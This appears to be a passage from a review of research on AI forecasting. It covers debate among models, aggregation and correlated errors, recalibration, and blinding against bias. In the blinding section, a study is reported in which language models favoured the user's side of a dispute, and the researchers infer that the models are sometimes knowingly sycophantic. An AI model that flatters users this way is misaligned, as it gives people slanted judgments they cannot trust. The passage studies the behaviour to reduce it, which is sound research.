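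Models can also share a bias from training, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models from different companies often made the same errors. A debate among the 241 models that gave similar estimates of existential risk from AI, for example, would have started with little disagreement.

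### Advocates before a judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how advocate debates affect the judgments of people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides for three turns each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Across all versions of the experiment, the researchers collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models.

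Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and people could question it, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so hearing both sides probably helped. However, guessing would be right half the time, and people started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Only about 90 of the 507 people took part in the debate version, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing.

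The model judges knew many of the answers already, and debate had mixed effects on them:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall came close (p = 0.068).

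In another version, Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which is closer to testing whether debate can correct a bias. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

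All of these questions have settled answers, and a judge may know the answer or recognize it when an advocate explains it. With a forecast, nobody knows yet whether the event will happen. Debate between advocates could also bias forecasts of rare events. If a disaster has a 3% chance, the advocate who argues that it will happen still gets as many words as the opponent. A judge who treats the two cases as equally strong will give a forecast far above 3%.

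### When a correct minority gives way

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven model judges deliberate after reading a debate. They assigned the judges' beliefs so that each panel started with a narrow majority for either the true or the false belief. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.

Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of those in the minority changed their answers during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

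This conformity would do little harm if mistaken judges gave way more often than correct ones. In uniform panels, the opposite happened:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

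In the uniform panels of three, correct minority judges reported slightly more confidence than incorrect ones, so lack of confidence doesn't explain why correct judges gave way. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false arguments may have been more persuasive, or that judges told to hold a false belief may have committed to it more strongly. If the second explanation is right, the pattern might not appear when models disagree naturally.

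The difference between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges (p < 0.001) but could easily be due to chance with three (p = 0.21). Judges in the mixed panels were also asked to imitate people from different demographic backgrounds, so the benefit may not come only from using different models.

A model may change its answer during a discussion without changing its underlying judgment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that models that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. Agreement at the end of a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the arguments were good.

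*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) shows how much a debate's accuracy depends on the majority. Ten copies of a small Llama model debated true-or-false questions, and some of them argued misleadingly. With nine honest copies, debate was right 74.0% of the time and a simulated prediction market 67.6%. With only one honest copy, debate was right 44.0% of the time and the market 59.6%. A forecaster that lacks a bias all the others share would be in a similar position to the one honest copy.

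### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that exchanging answers doesn't make models more accurate on average. They prove this for a simplified model of deliberation, in which each participant gives every possible answer a weight of belief and adds one unit to an answer's weight each time it sees that answer.

Suppose a model has 6 units behind the right answer and 4 behind the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then sees five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which brings its belief to 9 units against 6, still 60%. In general, if a model has total weight S, a share p of which is behind the right answer, and sees n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new share is

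(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

A single discussion can still raise or lower the share. If all five answers are right, it rises to 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 40%. These gains and losses cancel out on average, so the process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value.

The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the other participants are, on average, as accurate as the model itself. The second is that each model counts answers without judging the reasons behind them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one.

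Choi and colleagues then tested small models in groups of five copies on seven sets of questions. A single Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%. A majority vote on the five copies' first answers raised this to 76.9%, while the best form of debate reached only 73.8%, even though it also ended with a vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

Debate may have done worse than voting because discussion makes models' errors more alike, and a vote can't correct an error that most voters share. On arithmetic questions, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time before debate but only 67% after three rounds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that people's average prediction can similarly become less accurate when they see one another's predictions.

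Debate helped much more when Choi and colleagues broke their own assumption by using the answer key to stop models from abandoning right answers. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Encouraging the models to follow the majority doesn't require an answer key, which nobody has in practice, but it raised accuracy only to about 76%, slightly below the simple vote.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Suppose three models answer 20%, 30% and 40%, and each moves halfway toward the average. They now answer 25%, 30% and 35%, and the average is still 30%. If the true probability is 10%, the average is as wrong as before, but the closer agreement makes it look more certain. Discussion improves the average only if the better forecasts have more influence than the worse ones, or if a new fact or argument moves the whole group closer to the truth.

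### Deliberation on forecasting questions

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging independent forecasts is already a strong method, so deliberation should be compared with combining the models' first answers rather than with a single forecast. Three experiments allow roughly this comparison.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and revised its own once. The mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other groups contained three copies of one of these models.

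In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies forecast 44 results in the 2026 soccer World Cup. The models discussed each question in a simulated chat room until they agreed. They had no access to search, and they finished before each round of matches began.

Li and colleagues gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini different evidence about 375 questions from Polymarket. They collected up to 30 documents per question, showed the most relevant half to every copy and divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged forecasts and reasons once.

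| Experiment | Group | Brier score of combined first answers | Brier score after exchange | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Schramm | Different models, same evidence | 0.162 | 0.153 | −0.009 |
| Schneider and Schramm | Different models, divided evidence | 0.153 | 0.145 | −0.008 |
| Schneider and Schramm | Copies, same evidence | 0.171 | 0.177 | +0.007 |
| Schneider and Schramm | Copies, divided evidence | 0.169 | 0.170 | +0.001 |
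| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | Different models, no evidence supplied | 0.184 | 0.176 | −0.008 |
| Li and colleagues | Copies, divided evidence | 0.206 | 0.178 | −0.028 |

Lower scores are better. Because of rounding, some changes differ slightly from the difference between the scores shown. Only the World Cup comparison uses a simple average. Schneider and Schramm used the median of each group, and Li and colleagues used an average that gives extreme forecasts more weight.

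The change in the first row is the only statistically significant one in Schneider and Schramm's experiment (p = 0.014), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for the four kinds of group tested. Their results suggest a small benefit from debate between different models and none from debate between copies of the same model.

The World Cup result is less convincing than it looks. The market's favorites won 35 of the 44 contests, but the models' first answers gave them an average chance of only 63%, so raising those forecasts for almost any reason would have improved the score. Most of the gain came from 12 questions about group winners. Discussion raised the favorite's probability on all 12, and 11 of those favorites won. On the 32 knockout matches, the Brier score improved by only about 0.003.

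The answer format also changed. Before the discussion, each model divided 100 points among all the teams, but afterward the group named one winner and gave its probability. Asking for a single winner might by itself raise the favorite's probability. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was also more accurate alone than the deliberating groups, though nobody could have known in advance which model would do best.

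Li and colleagues report the largest gain, but their test partly measured whether models could find answers that already existed. They accepted documents from any time before a question's official resolution date, and some gave away the outcome. One question asked whether investors had committed more than $1.8 billion to a cryptocurrency sale. One copy of the model had read about huge demand and answered 86%. Another had found the actual total of $1.39 billion and a page showing that the market had already resolved to "No." After reading the others' reasons, the first copy lowered its forecast to 11%.

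This shows that models can share a decisive fact and act on it, which violates the assumption in *Debate or Vote* that every answer counts equally. It is weaker evidence that deliberation helps when no document contains the answer.

### When is a debate worth holding?

Having different evidence helps models most clearly when they explain their reasons to each other. When Li and colleagues had the copies exchange only their forecasts and yes-or-no predictions, the Brier score was 0.211, slightly worse than with no exchange. When the copies also shared their reasons, the score improved to 0.178, but it worsened to 0.196 after a third round of forecasts.

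Their mathematical argument for dividing the evidence is that models that read different documents make less similar errors. Let c be the weight of shared documents in each model's error, and suppose that shared and private documents cause equally variable errors that are independent of each other. The correlation between two models' errors is then

c² / (c² + (1 − c)²).

This equals 0.5 when c is 0.5, and 0.94 when c is 0.8. But the formula assumes that all error comes from the documents. If a model exaggerates the risk of famine whatever it reads, all its copies will do the same, and dividing the documents among them won't help.

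Different documents can also contain the same information. Three copies forecast whether Israel would strike Iran by November 30, each after reading different reports of the strikes in June. All three answered 98%, then moved above 99% after the exchange. The question resolved to "No," probably because its rules didn't count the June strikes.

Debate between different models is a safer choice than debate between copies of one model, though the reason is uncertain. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that copies gained nothing from deliberation when they estimated the number of disks in a jar or reviewed scientific papers, while mixed groups improved on both tasks. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cautions that research on mixed groups has not directly measured whether their members make different errors. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) has one model play several experts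 with different backgrounds, which is simpler to set up, but every expert has the same training.

Copies may still benefit from a second look. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a question about whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 "on November 28" was misread by all three copies as "by November 28". They gave probabilities of 93 to 97%, then all revised them to 3% after the exchange. They might have made the same correction just by rereading the question, so a fair test of deliberation also needs a group that reconsiders without seeing anyone else's answer.

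An advocate debate needs a judge who can check the advocates' claims. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. They cite experiments in which debate helped model judges when the advocates could read a text the judges couldn't. An advocate in a forecasting debate can similarly supply a base rate or a recent report. But a judge who can't verify this information, for example by searching for the source, can only reward the advocate who sounds more convincing.

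Whoever runs the debate should also record every model's first answer, because disagreement disappears quickly. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification vote corrected errors when it was held before the debate but had no effect when it was held afterward.

Suppose three models first answer 20%, 22% and 40%, then all settle on 35%. Someone who sees only the final forecasts has no reason to question them. The first answers show that one model disagreed with the other two, which is a reason to check whether it had found better evidence or had only read the colleague's guess. Their average, about 27%, can also be compared with the final forecast. Over many questions, checking both against the outcomes would show whether discussion had made the forecasts better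 or worse.

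## Does averaging many forecasts remove bias?

Averaging several forecasts from a model reduces noise but leaves any bias they share. Suppose a model's forecasts of a risk are 8 percentage points too high on average, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points. The typical error of a single run, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is √(8² + 6²), or 10 points. Averaging ten independent runs divides the variance by ten, from 36 to 3.6, so the typical error falls to √(64 + 3.6), or about 8.2 points. Averaging a hundred runs lowers it to 8.02, but no number of runs can lower it below the shared bias of 8 points.

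### When forecasts share their errors

Averaging different models could do better, because their biases might cancel. If one model is 8 points too high and another is 4 points too low, their average is only 2 points too high. How much cancels depends on how closely the errors are correlated. If n forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

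Var(average) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/n, as for independent runs. As n grows, the variance approaches ρσ², which further forecasts can't remove. The formula also implies that n correlated forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. If ten models all had the 8-point bias from the first example, and the rest of their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of their average would be 9.2 points instead of 8.2.

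*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this correlation for Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The study collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models. It split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share, and the individual run's deviation from that average. The shared part typically accounted for about 91% of the variance in error.

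Thirty runs of one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the runs reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79%. The runs were uncorrelated once the researchers subtracted the error common to all of them, so averaging removed noise as the theory predicts, but there was very little noise to remove.

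The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the 1.7% shouldn't be applied to a leading model that searches the web. Such a model may find different articles on each run, which would make its forecasts vary more and leave more variation for averaging to reduce.

### Do different models make different errors?

In the Fermi data, answers from different models had a correlation of about 0.59, well below the 0.91 for runs of the same model. Even at the lower correlation, thirty answers are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. All 15 models overestimated on average, ten of them clearly. Because the biases had the same sign, averaging the models did not reduce the bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four.

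Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer on exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting doesn't show which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

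The evidence from forecasts points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast soccer matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The models' three-outcome Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and averaging all seven forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047. But some agreement is desirable, because good forecasters who read the same team news should give similar answers. One of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate as the bookmakers.

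*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The study concludes that the three models are effectively one oracle with noise. The figure overstates how similar their forecasts are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters give answers that vary independently around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their forecasts would be correct on average and uncorrelated with each other, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.95.

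The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 points on average. Averaging their forecasts gives a bias of 11 points, which is worse than Claude's 7 points alone.

### What a crowd of models can gain

Interest in crowds of models grew after a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes how they had 12 models forecast 31 questions from a live tournament and took the median answer to each. The result was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. This early demonstration was important because the models couldn't have known the outcomes. But 31 questions are too few to detect a moderate difference, so the experiment didn't establish that the two crowds were equally good.

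An average has one guaranteed advantage. For any set of forecasts p₁ to pₙ with average m, and an outcome y coded 0 or 1,

(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the average forecast is lower than the average squared error of the individual forecasts by exactly their variance. Suppose two models forecast 20% and 40%, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. The average forecast is still less accurate than the 20% forecast.

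In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used this identity to explain which models are worth combining. They had five models forecast 113 Metaculus questions and tried all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from them, with at most three from any one model. The best combination took two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

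Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and give no margins of error, so the evidence for Grok's value is suggestive at best. A different model could add the most on another set of questions.

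Weak members can also make an average less accurate, as in the Metaculus team of all 274 bots. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament about the prospects of new ventures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 alone, where higher is better. Combining it with the best human expert lowered the score to 0.67, and an ensemble of all 20 models also did worse than Gemini. Adding one other strong model raised the score to 0.77, but that gain could be luck. Still, a forecaster doesn't know in advance which model will do best, and averaging protects them from relying only on a bad one.

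### Weights learned from outcomes

Forecasts can also be averaged with unequal weights. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench to test whether two weaker models could together match the strongest in their group. The study learned the weights from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. With learned weights, 28% of 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% for a simple average. A third of the simple averages were worse than the better member of the pair. Using three models instead of two helped slightly, but adding a fourth or fifth didn't help further.

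Because the weights did not have to add up to one, this method could remove bias as well as noise. Suppose two models whose forecasts have usually been too high give 40% and 30%. A simple average gives 35%, but weights of 0.4 each give 28%. Peng and colleagues report that correcting the individual models can't generally explain the whole gain. They split the questions at random, so closely related questions may have appeared in both halves, which would make the weights look more reliable than they are.

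Douven learned weights for 15 models from 160 older prediction market questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended. The learned combinations had better Brier scores than every individual model and every kind of simple average. A logistic regression, which only weights the models, did about as well as a neural network. However, the models had no access to search and remained substantially less accurate than the market.

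In both studies, the correction came from past outcomes. Comparing the models' forecasts only with one another could not have shown that they were all too high.

### Five estimates in one reply

Asking a model for several estimates in one reply costs less than running it several times, but the estimates aren't independent. The model writes them one after another and can arrange them around the answer it would give if asked for only one. Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and calculated the weighted average. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number, and gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

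Jhang planned 45 statistical tests before collecting the main data. Eleven confirmed an effect in a particular direction, but several of these concerned biases in ordinary answers, not the five-estimate format. Only one effect clearly exceeded the threshold for importance Jhang had set in advance, and it was harmful. When GPT-OSS-120B had been told that something happened and was then asked how likely it was, the five-estimate format moved its answers about 10 points further from 100%. This may be because a list of different estimates has to include some below 100%. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, the format reduced this error by about 4 points.

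Results on anchoring were also mixed. Asking for five estimates cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20.

A later experiment with four other configurations, mostly open models, tested the request for weights separately. The updating problems asked for a probability that follows from Bayes' rule. The framing problems gave either success rates or failure rates for two groups and asked for the combined success rate. These are the average errors in percentage points, along with the gap between a model's answers to the two wordings:

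| What the prompt asked for | Error, updating | Error, framing | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic, then one answer | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking the models for weights made all three measures worse by 2 to 4 points. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates, the results changed by less than 0.1 points, so the request must have changed the estimates the models wrote.

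Weighted estimates were worse than one direct answer on the updating problems and better on the framing problems, though one model, Gemma 4, accounted for much of that improvement. Asking for the arithmetic first worked far better than either method, but most forecasts have no such arithmetic to do.

### The AIA Forecaster, step by step

*AIA Forecaster*, the November 2025 report by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, tests several ways of combining separate runs. In *AIA Forecaster*, ten copies of OpenAI's o3 each research a question independently, choosing their own news searches and following up on what they find. Each writes its reasoning and a probability. The system then combines the ten forecasts and adjusts the result with a formula. These are the Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions:

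| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and merges them | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, then recalibrated | 0.1076 |

By the identity above, the 0.0042 improvement from averaging equals the average squared distance between a single run and the mean of its set of ten, so the typical distance was about 6.5 percentage points. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the noise. Averaging more runs could therefore improve the score by at most roughly 0.0047 over a single run, to 0.1135.

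The model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than their mean. It had no information that the ten runs lacked, and its reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers. For example, if nine runs give 10% and one gives 60% with a vivid account of what could go wrong, the mean is 15%, but a model that gives too much weight to that account might answer 30%.

The supervisor listed the points on which the runs disagreed, such as the correct base rate, then searched for facts to settle them. It also rated its confidence that its new forecast was an improvement. The system used the new forecast only if that confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean. The supervisor scored 0.1125, slightly better than the estimated limit for averaging.

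The supervisor therefore differed from the model that only read in two ways: it had new facts, and it discarded every revision it was not highly confident about. The report doesn't test these differences separately. The supervisor's improvement over the mean is also small, at 0.0015, and could partly be luck. The complete system, with both the supervisor and recalibration, has the same reported score as the recalibrated mean, 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything after recalibration.

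These were backtests, and the researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing suspicious results barely changed the score. On a harder set of 322 prediction market questions, each asked at five dates, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A combination with about two-thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106, because adding a less accurate forecaster to the market price can still improve the forecast if their errors are different enough.

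### Hedging toward 50%

The largest gain in the table came from recalibration. *AIA Forecaster* reports that models give forecasts too close to 50%. For example, a model might forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. The researchers suspect that post-training causes this, and they found that changing the prompt did little to fix it.

The two examples of hedging are not very convincing. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month. That was a sensible forecast, even though the index did rise, because the historical rate was about 61%. In the other, o3 estimated that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of not being broken in any given week, then lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknown risks. But the question covered a month that included the Paris Olympics, so some extra caution was reasonable. The improvement in the Brier score is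 much better evidence of hedging.

The correction multiplies the log odds of each forecast by √3, about 1.73:

new log odds = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p)).

A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5 and log odds of 0.405. Multiplying the log odds by √3 gives 0.702, or a probability of about 67%. The same adjustment changes 80% to 92% and 30% to 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It improved the Brier score of the mean from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with the largest gains on forecasts between 60% and 80%.

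The number √3 comes from earlier theoretical work, and the researchers used it to avoid tuning the system to the benchmark. When they learned the correction from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so the right amount of correction varies between question sets. The best multiplier for the superforecasters' median was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Combined human forecasts needed the correction too, so hedging by language models can't be the whole explanation.

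One likely reason, which Peng and colleagues review, is that people who know different things should become more confident when they agree. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that raises its probability to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the two combined multiply the odds by 49/9. This gives a probability of 84%, while a simple average stays at 70%. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would be right. The correction should therefore depend on how much evidence the forecasters share, but a fixed multiplier can't adjust for that.

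This multiplier also cannot correct a lean toward "yes", because it moves forecasts away from 50% equally in both directions. A more general version of the formula adds a constant to the log odds, which can shift every forecast downward. But no formula of this kind can identify which questions a model has misjudged. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction to Fermi questions with known answers, it removed the models' overall bias but left their errors on particular questions almost unchanged.

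### What recalibration does to a rare risk

A 2% risk has odds of 1 to 49 and log odds of −3.89. Multiplying the log odds by √3 gives −6.74, or odds of about 1 to 846. The same formula that moved a 60% forecast by only 7 points therefore reduces a 2% forecast seventeenfold, to 0.12%.

That might be right. If models hedge toward 50%, they presumably overstate many small risks, and some events they put at 2% may really have a risk as low as 0.12%. But the benchmark provides almost no evidence about this, because errors on small risks barely change a Brier score. If the true risk is 2%, lowering the forecast from 2% to 0.12% adds only 0.00035 to the expected squared error on that question, far less than the average gain of 0.0064 per question.

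The more dangerous error can even get the better Brier score. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 2% is too high by a factor of two, and a forecast of 0.12% is too low by a factor of more than eight. The 0.12% forecast still scores slightly better on average, because it is closer to 1% in absolute terms.

Independent evidence can also justify raising a low average forecast. Suppose a disaster has a base rate of 1%, and two forecasters find independent warning signs that each raise the risk to 2%. Each sign roughly doubles the odds, so together they raise the risk to about 4%. The formula would instead cut the average forecast from 2% to 0.12%. It should push forecasts away from the base rate, but it pushes them away from 50%, so it treats a forecast of 2% as strong evidence that the disaster won't happen.

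This difference can change a decision. Suppose a $5 million barrier would prevent a flood that would do $1 billion of damage. At a risk of 2%, the expected damage is $20 million, so the barrier is worth building. At 0.12%, the expected damage is only $1.2 million, which is less than the barrier would cost.

The choice of average matters more for rare risks. If three models forecast 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 3.7%, but averaging their log odds gives 1.0%. The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, which could reflect a real danger that the other two models missed or could be a mistake. On the AIA Forecaster's benchmark, by contrast, the mean and the median had almost identical scores.

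Other systems adjust small forecasts in the opposite direction. Aitchison and colleagues limited every combined forecast to between 5% and 95%, partly because their scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for forecasting 0% for an event that then happens. Their procedure would report a 2% risk as 5%, about 42 times the AIA Forecaster's 0.12%. Both adjustments are reasonable for winning tournaments, but anyone using such a system to assess the risk of a catastrophe should ask for the unadjusted forecast.

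## Which outside checks can correct a biased forecast?

The surest way to stop an irrelevant number from affecting a forecast is to remove the number before the model answers. Training models on the outcomes of past events has the best evidence for improving forecast accuracy in general. Coherence checks reveal many errors but rarely correct them. All of these methods compare a model's answers with each other or with real events, so they can work even if the model does not detect its own bias.

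### Removing a fact instead of ignoring it

Blinding means removing possibly biasing information before the model answers, so the model doesn't have to correct for it. If the information stays in the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, the model still processes it and has to estimate how it would have answered without it. That estimate requires self-knowledge that models mostly lack.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. The researchers measured the log odds of "yes" over "no", and how far each answer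 was from the blinded one:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a version without them, with the original still in view | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A difference of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%, but it might not change the decision of a model that was already nearly certain.

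Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even though most of the instructions reduced the average differences between groups. The same could happen with forecasts. Suppose a model answers 24% when blinded to any anchor, 30% after a high anchor and 20% after a low one. An instruction that changes the last two answers to 11% and 9% nearly closes the gap between them but moves both far from 24%.

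Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer of a blinded copy of itself. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no instruction, and no significant race or gender bias remained.

They also tested sycophancy, using 60 disputes such as one between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts, and only the label identifying the user's side changed. Switching the label moved Qwen's answers by 16.1 in log odds and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it lean against the user by 5.9, while Qwen strongly favored the user whatever the instruction.

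The blinded copy's verdict reduced this bias much more than the instructions did, but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 followed verdicts that favored the user 83% of the time and other verdicts 76% of the time. Christian and Mazor infer that the models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that a model weighs the verdict against its own judgment, which already leans toward the user. Either way, using the blinded answer directly avoids the problem.

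### Blinding an anchored forecast

Christian and Mazor's method should transfer easily to forecasts, though they did not test it on them. In the recession example, the model answered 30% after reading that a colleague had guessed 40%. A program could send the same question, without the guess, to several fresh copies of the model. If they answer 20% on average, the guess raised this forecast by 10 points. Nobody can measure an influence on a single human judgment this precisely, because a person can't answer again without remembering the guess.

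If the guess is worthless, the user should take the 20%. If the colleague knows something about recessions, the user can decide how much weight the guess deserves. With a weight of one quarter, the forecast is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40%, or 25%. The original answer of 30% implicitly gave the guess a weight of one half.

Hiding a useful number, such as a market price, can make a model's forecast much worse. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Polymarket questions with and without the market price. Hiding the price worsened the Brier scores of four leading models by 0.055 to 0.075. It is probably best to get a forecast made without the price first and then combine it with the price, as researchers did with the AIA Forecaster.

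Blinding also requires someone to find every trace of the suspect information. When Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write its own blinded prompts after telling it to ignore race and gender, a third of the prompts still contained gendered pronouns. In a forecast, a news article that quotes the same 40% would reintroduce the anchor. Blinding has no effect on biases from training, because every copy of the model shares them.

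### A bettor's sure profit

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and, in a separate session, gives a 50% chance that it won't happen. If the model treated these as fair prices, it would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor could sell it both tickets for $1.10. The bettor would then pay out $1 on exactly one ticket and keep $0.10 whether or not the event happens. *OptimismBench* used the same comparison in its paired questions about success and failure.

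Paleka and colleagues measure the guaranteed profit in a simulated market whose prices move as the bettor trades. If the model gives the event a probability p and its opposite a probability n, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Forecasts of 60% and 50% give a V of about 0.010, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing the check. Forecasts of 1% and 89% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but their V is 0.057. This greater sensitivity near 0% and 100% is useful for rare risks, where a few points can be most of the forecast. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on more than half of the question pairs.

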